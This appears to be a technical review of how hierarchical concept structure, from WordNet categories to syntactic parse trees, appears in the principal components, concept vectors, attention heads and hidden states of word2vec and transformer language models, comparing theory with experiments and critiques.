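$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together within a short stretch of text, and $P_i$ is the probability of word $i$. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one vector. In a simplified version of its training, the inner products of these vectors are close to $M$. The central assumption is that $M_{ij} = f(\mathrm{dist}(i,j))$, so $M_{ij}$ depends only on the tree distance between the two words.

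Their first theorem sorts the eigenvectors of $M$ into two kinds. A depth component gives the same value to all words at the same depth. A split component belongs to one inner node. It is zero outside the branches below that node and has opposite signs on the two sides. Split components resemble Haar wavelets, which are step functions that compare neighbouring halves of a line at finer and finer scales.

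The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the two branches below "animal" leaves all tree distances unchanged, so any word outside those branches is equally far from a bird and from the corresponding fish. The bird and the fish have opposite signs in the split pattern, so their contributions to that word's entry cancel when the pattern is multiplied by $M$. The product is therefore zero outside the pattern's own branches.

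The second theorem ranks the components by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth component that has the same sign everywhere. Among the splits, the leading component of a higher node has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a lower node's leading component.

For the four concepts plus "animal", "plant" and "organism", and with $f(d) = 2^{-d}$, the eigenvalues are:

| Eigenvalue | Kind | Pattern |
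|---|---|---|
| 2.64 | Depth | All seven words have the same sign |
| 1.50 | Split at "organism" | Animal, bird and fish against plant, flower and "tree" |
| 0.75 | Split at "animal" | Bird against fish |
| 0.75 | Split at "plant" | Flower against "tree" |
| 0.66 | Depth | Organism, animal and plant against the four leaves |
| 0.375 | Split at "organism" | Animal, flower and "tree" against plant, bird and fish |
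| 0.32 | Depth | Animal and plant against the rest |

The sixth pattern gives "animal" the same sign as the leaves of the plant branch, even though the inner products follow the tree perfectly. This happens because the pattern compares the two branches a second time, with opposite signs for the inner nodes and the leaves. So a late component that seems to contradict the tree is not necessarily evidence against it.

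This table uses the vectors without subtracting the mean of the seven words. Ordinary PCA centres the vectors by subtracting that mean, so the second component here is the first in an ordinary PCA plot. After centring, that component explains 34% of the variance, and the two sibling splits explain 17% each. A depth component, which separates general words from specific ones, comes next with 16%, so a slight change in the data could move it ahead of the sibling splits.

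Including the inner nodes partly determines the order of the splits, even if similarity doesn't fall with distance. "Animal" and "plant" are siblings, so the contrast between those two words alone is as strong as the contrast between bird and fish, and adding the leaves can only raise the leading eigenvalue of the split at "organism". If similarity does fall with distance, the leading component also puts the whole animal branch on one side and the whole plant branch on the other. Without the inner nodes, as in the four-concept example, the order depends on $a > b$.

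The theorems together rest on these assumptions:

- The tree is complete, with two branches at every inner node and all leaves at the same depth. The same ordering holds for any other fixed number of branches.
- After the correction for word frequency, co-occurrence depends only on tree distance, without random fluctuations.
- Similarity is positive at every distance and falls strictly as distance grows.
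- $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, and the vectors have enough dimensions to hold all the components.

The last assumption is the easiest to relax. When $M$ has negative eigenvalues, the vectors can reproduce only its positive part, but the results still apply if that part depends only on tree distance. Only experiments can show whether real word2vec and Gemma vectors come close enough to these conditions.

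### Noise and irregular trees

Noise can separate equal eigenvalues and rotate the components. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the sine of a component's rotation angle is at most roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the component's eigenvalue and the nearest other one. In the four-concept example, the gap between 1.2 and 0.4 is 0.8, so a disturbance of size 0.1 rotates the animal–plant component by about 7° at most. The sibling splits have equal eigenvalues, so they can rotate by any angle within their shared plane, but the plane itself is as stable as the first component.

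When the inner nodes are included and the vectors are centred, the two sibling splits each have an eigenvalue of 0.75, and the nearest depth component has 0.72. These values are so close that the same disturbance can mix all three components, so PCA no longer reliably recovers even the plane spanned by the sibling splits.

The exact result fails for irregular trees even without noise. If we remove "flower", "tree" becomes the only plant and joins "organism" by a single branch of length 0.8. The walk from "bird" to "organism" still totals 1.2, but the walk from "tree" now totals 0.8, so the split is no longer an exact eigenvector before centring. However, Gorman and Lladser show that a split mixes directly only with splits above or below it on the same path, and that in most large random trees nearly all pairs of splits don't mix directly.

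Nava and Wyart treat irregular WordNet trees as disturbances of the symmetric case. This is reasonable for small irregularities, but a lopsided vocabulary can do as much harm as lopsided sampling. For example, suppose a vocabulary has ten bird species, ten fish species, one flower and one "tree", each with a single vector. If two species of the same group have an inner product of 0.8 and the other numbers stay the same, the bird–fish split has a scatter of 2.20, compared with 2.02 for the animal–plant split. Averaging occurrences can't help because every word already counts once. The researcher has to choose a similar number of words from each branch or give the words unequal weights.

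### Networks that learn broad distinctions first

An earlier paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), explains the same order through training. Its network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. The network is linear with one hidden layer, so it just multiplies the input by two learned matrices in turn.

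They generate the training data from a tree. Each property starts at the root as +1 or −1 with equal probability and flips with a small probability on every branch on the way down to the items. Items that separated recently share most of their properties, so their similarity falls with their distance in the tree. The resulting table of items and properties has one singular value for each distinction, and broader distinctions have larger ones. Starting from very small weights, the network learns a distinction with singular value $s$ in a time of about

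$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is the small strength that the distinction has at the start.

The singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of the items' similarity matrix. For the four concepts, the ratio of the singular values is $\sqrt{1.2/0.4} \approx 1.73$, so, ignoring the logarithm, the network takes about 1.7 times as long to separate bird from fish as to separate animals from plants. A network with a single matrix learns every distinction in nearly the same time, $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$. With two matrices, the update to each matrix is multiplied by the other matrix, so a distinction grows faster the stronger it already is, and the network learns strong distinctions first.

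This order also affects what PCA finds in the hidden layer. Partway through training, the hidden vectors may differ only between animals and plants, and a plot would show two groups with no subgroups even though the data form a full tree. The network can also generalise falsely at this stage. In an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, it temporarily raises its prediction that salmon can fly, because it has learned that animals differ from plants but not yet how fish differ from birds. At the end of training, the scatter of each hidden component is proportional to its singular value. For the four concepts, the three components then have 46%, 27% and 27% of the scatter, so the hidden layer still shows the tree, but its first component is less dominant than in the data.

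Saxe and colleagues also describe hierarchies in which finer distinctions come first, which can happen when categories at a lower level have negative similarity. For example, if the inner product is −0.2 between siblings and 0.1 between an animal and a plant, the sibling splits have eigenvalues of 1.2 and the broad split has an eigenvalue of only 0.6. The labels still form a tree, but similarity no longer decreases with distance in the tree.

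The proof covers linear networks with uncorrelated inputs, although its results resemble those of earlier simulations of a nonlinear network trained on animals and plants. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) applies the idea to language modelling. It uses a table of which words can follow which contexts, and a simplified model in which training can move each context's vector freely. For sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the table's largest singular value corresponds to the distinction between plants and animals, and the next largest to the distinction between mammals and other animals. Under a squared-error loss, the model again learns the distinctions with larger singular values sooner.

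This order need not last until the end of training. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) uses three artificial datasets in which every context has a different next token. The vectors still cluster by shared attributes early in training, but with enough capacity and time they end up equally far apart. All components with nonzero variance then have equal variance, so PCA on the finished model would not show the earlier clusters.

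## Word-category hierarchies in language models and their explanations

Several teams have tested whether trained language models arrange words by category, mostly using WordNet as the reference tree. They find that the models' word vectors follow the tree to some extent. But one widely cited test also gives positive results for meaningless categories, and researchers disagree about where the arrangement comes from.

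### Concept vectors and right angles

Park and colleagues begin with what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding a vector $\ell$ to the last hidden state changes the log-odds between two possible next words, $y_1$ and $y_0$, by

$$\ell\cdot(g_{y_1}-g_{y_0})$$

where $g_y$ is the whitened unembedding vector of word $y$. The animal vector should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over cats or mammals over birds, so it needs the same inner product with every animal word. Its inner product with all other words should be zero. Park and colleagues also give the vector a length, chosen so that every animal word satisfies

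$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot g_y = \lVert \ell_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2$$

The right angles follow from this. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so it has this same inner product with the animal vector. In the simplest case, the mammal vector is the average of the mammal words' vectors, which gives

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot \ell_{\text{mammal}} = \lVert \ell_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

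The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. Park and colleagues prove this for any concept vectors with the required properties. They also prove that the difference between the bird and mammal vectors is perpendicular both to the animal vector and to the difference between the animal and plant vectors.

A real model can only approximate these properties, so the team estimates each concept vector from a list of words. The list for a WordNet category contains the words for everything below it, including plurals and capitalised forms. If $\mu_w$ is the mean of those words' whitened vectors and $\Sigma_w$ is their covariance, the estimate is

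$$u_w = \frac{\Sigma_w^{-1}\mu_w}{\lVert\Sigma_w^{-1}\mu_w\rVert}, \qquad \ell_w = (u_w\cdot\mu_w)\,u_w$$

This picks the direction $u_w$ along which the words' average is large compared with their spread. Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 numbers and many categories have far fewer words than that, so their $\Sigma_w$ has no ordinary inverse. The paper instead uses a regularised estimate of the covariance and a pseudo-inverse.

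They estimated a vector for each of 593 noun categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, using 70% of the category's words. They then projected the remaining 30% onto that vector, on a scale where 1 means full membership. For most categories, the held-out words were close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0.

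Adding the difference between two parent vectors also shifted the odds between words of those parents, but barely changed the odds between words of two child categories. This result comes from the inner product above, so it is the same in every context and does not describe earlier layers. In slides for a talk on the work, Park and colleagues extend the orthogonality check to the full WordNet hierarchy and compare it with shuffled vectors.

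### Meaningless categories pass too

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated this analysis and found right angles for random categories and untrained unembedding vectors. The random categories were five groups of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". In another set, made up of emotions, words for joy scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although they should lie on its negative side.

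The critique attributes this to whitening in a space with many dimensions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. The right angles would then hold for any nested categories someone made up. For example, take six words, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and call a a "lant". In coordinates for the six words, the two concept vectors and their difference are

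$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac13(1,1,1,0,0,0), \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}} = (1,0,0,0,0,0), \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac13(2,-1,-1,0,0,0)$$

The difference is perpendicular to the blegg vector because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of any group inside a larger group, whatever the words mean.

Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be perpendicular. But two random directions in that space are nearly perpendicular, since the cosine between them has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{2048}\approx 0.022$. The critique argues that the result is meaningful only if concept vectors are clearly closer to perpendicular than random directions are.

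A common control is to replace a category's true parent with a random one and check that the right angle between the parent vector and the child–parent difference disappears. It does, but overlap between the child's and parent's word lists is enough to explain this. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular, and the researcher estimates a child from 50 words and its parent from 500, with 35 words in both lists. The cosine between the parent vector and the difference is −0.10 for the true parent and −0.30 for an unrelated parent of the same size with no shared words. The control therefore separates true parents from random ones even when the vectors contain no information about meaning.

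A reader commenting on the critique made a related point about a plot by Park and colleagues, in which mammal words score high on both the animal and mammal axes. Because mammal words helped determine both axes, the reader couldn't see how the plot could have looked different, whether the categories were animals or nonsense.

The test on held-out words gives good evidence for categories in Gemma's vocabulary, and the right angles add little to it. In the six-word example, a blegg vector estimated from a and b alone has an inner product of 0 with c, so c would not count as a blegg. Gemma's held-out words, however, have inner products near 1 with their category's vector, which means that words in a WordNet category share a direction that generalises to new members.

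### Parents and siblings in hidden states

Unembedding vectors exist only for single tokens. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, studied hidden states in 19 language models and 25 vision transformers. They took concepts from a large image collection with WordNet labels and represented each by the average vector of its members, after PCA and whitening.

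The cosine between a parent and its child averaged about 0.72 across layers and pairs. The difference between child and parent was nearly perpendicular to the parent, with a cosine of about 0. Two siblings' differences from their shared parent had a cosine of about −0.30, so siblings tend to differ from the parent in opposing directions. The same pattern appeared at every layer.

Averaging could produce two of these three numbers. If a parent's vector is the mean of its children's vectors, the children's differences from the parent sum to zero. The average inner product of these differences with the parent is therefore zero, even if none of them is perpendicular to it. For example, children at (4, 1) and (2, −1) have a mean of (3, 0), and their differences from the parent have cosines of 0.71 and −0.71 with it. Subtracting the mean also makes the average cosine between siblings' differences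 negative. If the differences are equally long, it is −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five. How much of the result this explains depends on how close each parent's vector is to the mean of its children's vectors. The spread of the individual cosines would be more informative than their mean.

Comparing different models avoids this problem. Shang and colleagues rotated one model's space to match another's, then compared the two models' directions from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog. The mean cosine was 0.91 between pairs of language models, 0.73 between pairs of vision models and 0.49 between a language model and a vision model. It was near zero for randomly initialised networks. Averaging within one model can't explain this close agreement between independently trained models.

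### Linear maps from child to parent

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, asked whether a simple function can find a concept's parent from the concept's hidden state. Their five trees cover locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. Many entries, such as "Babe Ruth", have several tokens. For each model, they kept only the links it identified correctly in a multiple-choice test.

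For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", the method approximates how the model gets from the hidden state of "Osaka" in an earlier layer to a vector for "Japan" in a later one. It measures how the later vector responds to small changes in the earlier one and averages over examples, which gives a linear map

$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

The team fitted a separate map for each level of each tree, such as one from city to country and another from country to region. Running the city-to-country map backwards turns the vector for "Japan" into a direction in the space of the cities' hidden states. The predicted country of a city is the one whose direction has the largest inner product with the city's hidden state.

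The team tested the maps on branches absent from training. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They also edited the hidden state at the child's last token in every layer, subtracting the direction for the true parent and adding the direction for a new one. An edit succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. The table compares the maps in Llama 3.1 8B with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier.

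| Tree | Accuracy, linear maps | Accuracy, classifier | Successful edits, linear maps | Successful edits, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The classifier can't predict a parent it has never seen, so it had to train on some of the test data, which gave it an advantage. The maps still did better everywhere. But the scores average over levels, and choosing among the four to six categories at the top level of each tree is easier than choosing among hundreds.

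The mistakes suggest that the levels of the hierarchy are partly independent. Llama correctly placed the Chinese city of Leping in Eastern Asia but wrongly placed it in India. It also classified the dolphin correctly as a cetacean but wrongly as a fish. A model that stored one consistent path through the tree would not give both answers in either case.

Being able to read the parent from a hidden state also doesn't guarantee that an edit can change it. In Qwen3 14B, the maps found the right parent for organisms 80% of the time, but only 12% of the edits succeeded. Successful edits are also limited because each changes one link. An edit that changes the model's answer for the city of Silvassa's country from India to Japan may or may not also change its answer for the city's region to Eastern Asia.

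Sakata and colleagues found that the maps worked best when restricted to about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. These subspaces differed between trees, but the arrangement inside them was similar. Their PCA plots of the hidden states, after transformation by the learned maps, show clear trees. The maps were learned from data about parents and children, so the plots are not evidence that PCA would find the same trees in the original hidden states.

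### Sampled WordNet trees in word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested the order of the principal components, which a nested list of words does not produce by itself. If all word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, every component would explain the same amount of variance, so the components would have no order.

They first checked that words close together in WordNet occur together more often. They counted pairs in English Wikipedia after removing every word outside their noun vocabulary, using a window of 16 nouns and giving closer pairs more weight. For the comparison with WordNet they kept 11,735 nouns, each with one clear meaning and a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. Their co-occurrence measure $M$ fell with tree distance $d$ roughly as

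$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

This gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.05 at distance three. The decline persisted among pairs whose closest shared ancestors were equally deep, so it does not only reflect how specific that ancestor is.

They then sampled complete binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, each with three levels below the root. Only 21 roots had enough descendants, and they drew up to 5,000 trees from each. For every tree, they compared three tables of inner products: one from the fitted curve, one from word2vec-style vectors, and one from Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors. They computed the word2vec-style vectors from the 2,048 largest positive eigenvalues of $M$ and their eigenvectors, without training a network.

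Individual components are a poor basis for comparison because the theory predicts ties. With the fitted curve, the eigenvalues for a 15-word tree begin at about 3.9, 3.4, 2.7, 2.7 and 2.2, followed by four at 1.8. The team therefore used the same overlap between subspaces that serves to compare two PCA fits, divided by $k$:

$$g(k) = \frac1k\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2$$

Here $U_k$ holds the top $k$ eigenvectors of the real table and $V_k$ those from the fitted curve. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and about $k/15$ for random ones. It is always 1 at $k=15$, so only smaller values of $k$ are informative. The score at $k=3$ also needs care, because the top three components include only one of the tied pair. A perfect tree could score as low as 0.67 there if the software returned a different combination of the tied components, but it would score 1 at $k=4$.

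To summarise all values of $k$, the team added up the amounts by which $g(k)$ exceeds $k/15$. This sum is 0 on average for random subspaces and 7 for a perfect match. They compared it with two kinds of shuffling:

- The first assigns vectors to words at random across the whole vocabulary. It tests whether the vectors have anything to do with the words' meanings.
- The second keeps the 15 vectors of each tree but puts them at random positions in it. It is stricter, because the words still belong to the same broad topic and only their arrangement is wrong.

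Both the word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the theory better than either kind of shuffling did. This held for trees below "organism" and "cognition" and across the other roots. In the organism example, the first component gave all words the same sign, and the second separated plants from animals. The next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees.

The result also held when the method changed. A power-law curve worked as well as an exponential one. Using smaller trees of seven words raised the number of roots from 21 to 144, and most of these still did better than the stricter shuffling. Gemma's vectors matched without whitening, as long as the team subtracted the mean. The objection to the orthogonality test therefore does not apply here, because neither whitening nor overlapping word lists can explain the match.

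The match was much weaker in hidden states than in unembedding vectors. The team gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words such as "Animal" and recorded the hidden state at the middle layer. The scores were still higher than those from both kinds of shuffling. They did not try other layers or put the words in sentences, so the scores may underestimate what hidden states contain.

Trees from the same root also share many of the same words, so the 5,000 trees provide far less evidence than 5,000 independent ones would. Complete trees of unambiguous words are unusually regular, so the experiments show that the predicted order appears in favourable parts of WordNet, but they do not show how well it holds for ambiguous words and lopsided branches.

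### Control over concepts or word co-occurrence

One explanation for this geometry is that it reflects how the model controls concepts. To make its output more "animal" without affecting the choice between mammals and birds, a model must keep the direction for "animal" perpendicular to the direction that separates mammals from birds. The other explanation is that the geometry is a by-product of which words appear near each other, and would emerge even if the model never used it.

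To support the second reading, Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors using only tree distance and the fitted curve, then ran Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on them. The differences between children and parents were nearly perpendicular to the parents, as in Gemma, and random parents gave clearly different results. This shows that the right angles can arise without a mechanism specific to hierarchies. But perpendicular vectors for meaningless words also pass the test, so passing it is weak evidence for the co-occurrence explanation as well.

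The order of the components favours the co-occurrence account more clearly. The functional account doesn't explain why broad distinctions should have more variance than fine ones, and it doesn't predict the same arrangement in word2vec, which doesn't control any output of this kind. The co-occurrence account predicts both, and both appeared. The co-occurrence account also predicts only approximate right angles, while the functional account predicts exact ones in the ideal case. That difference is hard to use to decide between the accounts, since Park and colleagues never expected training to reach the ideal.

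Still, the match with Gemma is a correlation. WordNet distance, co-occurrence and usefulness for prediction are correlated in ordinary English, so each could explain Gemma's vectors. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for function but "is not driven by it". Their mathematics supports this conclusion for word2vec, but the conclusion goes beyond the evidence for Gemma because they did not train a language model on text with different statistics.

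The vision models of Shang and colleagues are another reason for caution. The directions between concepts in vision models partly agree with those in language models. Yet some of these vision models learned from images without captions, so word co-occurrence can't have shaped their vectors. Perhaps images have similar statistics, with owls looking more like robins than like oaks. If so, the explanation would have to be broader than word counts.

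Researchers could test these explanations by training small language models on artificial text that contains only one of the possible causes. In one experiment, owls would appear near robins no more often than near oaks, but the same words could follow "owl" and "robin". The model would then need the category to predict the next word, but could not learn it from how often the nouns appear together. If the unembedding vectors still separated animals from plants, co-occurrence between the nouns could not be the whole explanation. The reverse experiment would often put owls near robins but make the category useless for prediction. Any hierarchy that appeared in that model would be a by-product of co-occurrence.

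An easier version of this test could use ordinary English. "Scalpel" and "hammer" are both tools but probably appear in quite different texts, whereas "scalpel" and "surgeon" often appear together. A researcher could check across many such pairs whether WordNet distance still predicts the inner products in Gemma after controlling for co-occurrence. Neither experiment would show whether the model uses the arrangement.

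### PCA within one category

In a sample of all organisms, the first principal components capture the broad splits, and the difference between two kinds of owl may appear in a much later component. Running PCA only on the members of one category removes the broad splits, so the finer ones can appear in earlier components.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long list. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic. In a Tree SAE, every feature below the top level has a parent and can be active only when its parent is. The main experiments use layer 5 of GPT-2 small and about 24,000 features.

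Knowing which features are active together is not enough to build such a tree. Earlier methods treated one feature as the parent of another if it was active nearly every time the other was. Under that rule, a feature active on 20% of all tokens became the parent of most others, although nobody could find a meaning in it. Such features point roughly along the first principal component of the hidden states. In another case, a feature for times of day and weekdays became the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on political words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's vector to point partly towards the child's concept.

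For the PCA plots, they chose one parent feature and collected hidden states on which its child features were active. They ran PCA on those states alone and plotted the first two components. They then drew each child's encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, in the same plane. In two of their three examples, the hidden states formed separate groups and each vector pointed towards its own group.

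This agreement partly follows from how features activate. A feature is active when the hidden state has a large inner product with its encoder vector, so the states that activate it tend to lie on that vector's side in the full space. The plot also shows that two components are enough to keep the children apart.

In the third example they were not, and one child's vector pointed away from its own group. Cao and colleagues say this often happens because PCA fails to separate the children or because several children are active on the same tokens. The second cause is probably rarer, since children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time on average.

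PCA can easily fail to separate distinct child categories. Suppose two equally common children lie 2 units apart along one direction, which gives that direction a variance of 1. If the hidden states of both children also vary along two other directions with variances of 4 and 3, perhaps because of position or sentence type, those directions become the first two components. The children then overlap in a plot of these two components, although the third would separate them.

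The number of children also matters, because a two-dimensional plot can show at most three groups at equal distances from one another. With seven children, some groups must overlap or look closer together than they are, even if nothing else varies. Checking further components, or averaging each child's hidden states before running PCA, would show whether the children are mixed or only look mixed in the plot.

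## Trying both tools where the correct tree is known

WordNet is only a rough guide to how a language model might arrange concepts. Nested phrases and brackets are easier to check, because linguists have parsed large amounts of English by hand, and researchers can generate artificial sequences from a tree they designed. In these tests, transformers often use the tree well, but their attention patterns don't always match it.

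### Attention heads and parsed English

A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on, here called its parent. In "The owl saw a fish", "The" depends on "owl", "a" on "fish", and both nouns on "saw". Clark and colleagues compared BERT's attention patterns with parses like this from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English. When BERT split a word into several tokens, they added up the attention to those tokens and averaged the attention from them, so that the attention from each word still summed to 1. They tested every head in both directions, from a word to its parent and from the parent to the word.

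A head can score well on such a test just by attending to the word a fixed distance away. In the example, the next word is the parent of "The", "owl" and "a", so a rule that always picks the next word gets three of the four links right. The team therefore compared the best head for each type of link with the best fixed offset for that type.

| Link to the parent | Best head | Best fixed offset | Lead |
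|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% | 46.8 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 94.3% | 51.7% | 42.6 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% | 41.7 |
| Clause that completes a verb | 48.8% | 12.4% | 36.4 |
| Subject | 58.5% | 45.5% | 13.0 |
| Verb particle, such as "up" in "gave up" | 99.1% | 91.4% | 7.7 |
| Noun compound | 70.4% | 70.2% | 0.2 |
| All links | 34.5% | 26.3% | 8.2 |

The particle head is almost perfect, but a particle usually comes right after its verb, so the head's accuracy is weak evidence that it responds to grammar. The clause head is wrong more than half the time, but it is about four times as accurate as any fixed offset, which is much better evidence. The 0.2-point lead for noun compounds may come merely from picking the best of 288 options (144 heads in two directions).

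The correct tree also depends partly on convention. In possessives, one head links the "'s" to the noun that follows, whereas the treebank links the word before the "'s" to that noun. The team counted the head's link as correct.

To find out how much of the parse the heads contain together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe that combines all their patterns. It gives word $i$ a probability of being the parent of word $j$:

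$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\, a^{k}_{ij} + u_k\, a^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $a^k_{ij}$ is head $k$'s attention from word $i$ to word $j$, and the probe learns the weights $w_k$ and $u_k$ from parsed sentences. In a second version, the weights depend on the two words, so the determiner head can count for more when one of them is "the". This version found the right parent for 77% of words. A small network given only the words and the distance between them scored well below that, as did the same probe on a BERT with random weights in all its layers.

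BERT's attention therefore contains much of the parse, but the pieces are spread over many heads, so a dendrogram of the heads wouldn't show it.

### A projection trained on parses

Hidden states can contain the same tree. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for a linear map $B$ that turns tree distances into distances between vectors:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{\text{tree}}(i,j)$$

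Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at word $i$ in one layer. The probe squares the distance because squared distances can match a tree exactly. To see this, suppose each link has its own axis and "saw" is at the origin. Every other word is placed by moving one unit along the axis of each link on its path from "saw". "Owl" is then at (1, 0, 0, 0), "The" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "fish" at (0, 0, 1, 0) and "a" at (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between "The" and "a" is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its squared length is 4, the number of links between the two words.

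PCA uses no parses, so directions with more variance can hide the tree. Suppose the four tree axes have a scale of 0.1 in the hidden states, while a direction for word frequency has a scale of 10. The first principal component will reflect word frequency, but the structural probe can learn to ignore frequency and multiply the tree axes by ten.

The drawback is that $B$ is trained on the correct trees, so a PCA plot made after applying it isn't independent evidence of tree structure. The same is true of plots made with the learned maps of Sakata and colleagues. As with other probes, a good score also doesn't show that the model uses the tree.

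### Sequences with part of the tree removed

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) removed one level of grammar from artificial sequences and left the rest intact, which nobody can do with English. Each sequence starts from a root, one of four symbols. The root produces a pair of symbols, each of these produces another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols. The transformer receives only these 16. Fixed probabilities determine which pairs a symbol can produce, and no two symbols can produce the same pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole tree from the bottom up.

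To cut the tree at level $k$, the team draws each symbol at that level independently, given the root, with the same probabilities it would have in the full tree. Below level $k$, the team generates pairs as usual. With $k=2$, for example, the sequence consists of four blocks of four tokens. Each block has its own subtree, and the blocks are related only through the root.

The team trained a separate model for each cut-off. Every model had four layers with one attention head each and learned to fill in a single hidden symbol. The table shows their attention patterns, averaged over 10,000 sequences.

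| Cut-off $k$ | Tokens in each block | Attention patterns after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Nearly uniform |
| 3 | 2 | Mostly between neighbours |
| 2 | 4 | Blocks of up to about 4 tokens |
| 1 | 8 | Blocks of several sizes, ordered by layer |
| 0 (full tree) | 16 | Much like $k=1$ |

The last two rows look alike because their trees have the same shape and differ only in the probabilities at the top. The rest of the table is strong evidence that the blocks come from the tree, because they shrink as the team removes levels while the architecture and the number of symbols stay the same.

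Averaging attention patterns across sequences works well here because the first and second tokens are siblings in every sequence. In English, two positions can be in the same phrase in one sentence and in different phrases in another, so averaging would obscure the tree structure.

Clustering the four heads of the full-tree model would probably miss its structure. If the heads spread their attention evenly over blocks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.31 bits between heads in neighbouring layers, 0.55 bits between heads two layers apart and 0.72 bits between the first and last. These distances place the heads in a row with no gaps to divide them into clusters, even though the heads represent a perfect hierarchy.

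We can recover the tree by clustering the positions instead. Adding the four idealised patterns gives a total weight of 0.94 between two tokens in the same pair, 0.44 between tokens that share only a block of 4, 0.19 for a block of 8, and 0.06 for the whole sequence. Hierarchical clustering with these weights as similarities would recover every level.

### Comparing the model with exact inference

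Because the team knows the rules, it can use belief propagation to calculate the best possible prediction for a hidden symbol. This method works up the tree from the visible symbols, computing how probable each symbol is at every node given what lies below, and then works back down to the hidden position. The transformer's probabilities came close to the exact ones, even though its training data contained only the correct symbols and no probabilities. They were also close on sequences of random symbols, though with more scatter.

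Garnier-Brun and colleagues ran a stricter test on a variant of the task in which the model had to name the root. They trained models on sequences with one cut-off and tested them on sequences with another. The models were as accurate as belief propagation using the training tree, even where that tree was wrong for the test data. This is better evidence than high accuracy alone, because few of the many methods that can get the right answers would lose accuracy in the same way.

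The transformer learned local structure first, unlike the networks of Saxe and colleagues, which learn broad categories before fine ones. Early in training, its predictions resembled those of belief propagation with the most heavily cut tree. They then matched versions with more and more levels, from neighbouring tokens up to the whole sequence. Correlations across the whole sequence are weak, so they take more training to learn than the strong correlations between neighbouring tokens.

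The hidden states showed the same progression across layers. The team froze the model and trained small networks to predict a token's ancestors from its hidden state. The networks could predict the parent after the first layer and the grandparent after the second, but at each layer they did worse on ancestors further up the tree. Knowing a token usually isn't enough to determine its grandparent, so attention must have brought in information from the rest of the block.

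Belief propagation needs eight steps for this tree, four up and four down, and the model has only four layers. The team proved that four layers are enough if the hidden states store some extra information during the upward steps. They don't claim that the trained model uses this construction. The attention patterns were less clear in models trained only to name the root. Those models make their prediction from all 16 final hidden states together, so no single token has to combine information from the whole tree.

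### How much of a hidden state each level occupies

Whether PCA shows an ancestor depends on how much of the variance in the hidden states the ancestor accounts for, and being able to predict the ancestor from a hidden state doesn't tell us that. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured that share in a five-layer transformer built like GPT-2. The data came from the Random Hierarchy Model, another generator of tree-shaped sequences. Its trees have five levels below the root and 32 possible symbols at each node. Each symbol can produce 8 different pairs of symbols, and no pair can come from more than one symbol. A tree has 63 nodes, but the transformer is given only the 32 tokens at the bottom.

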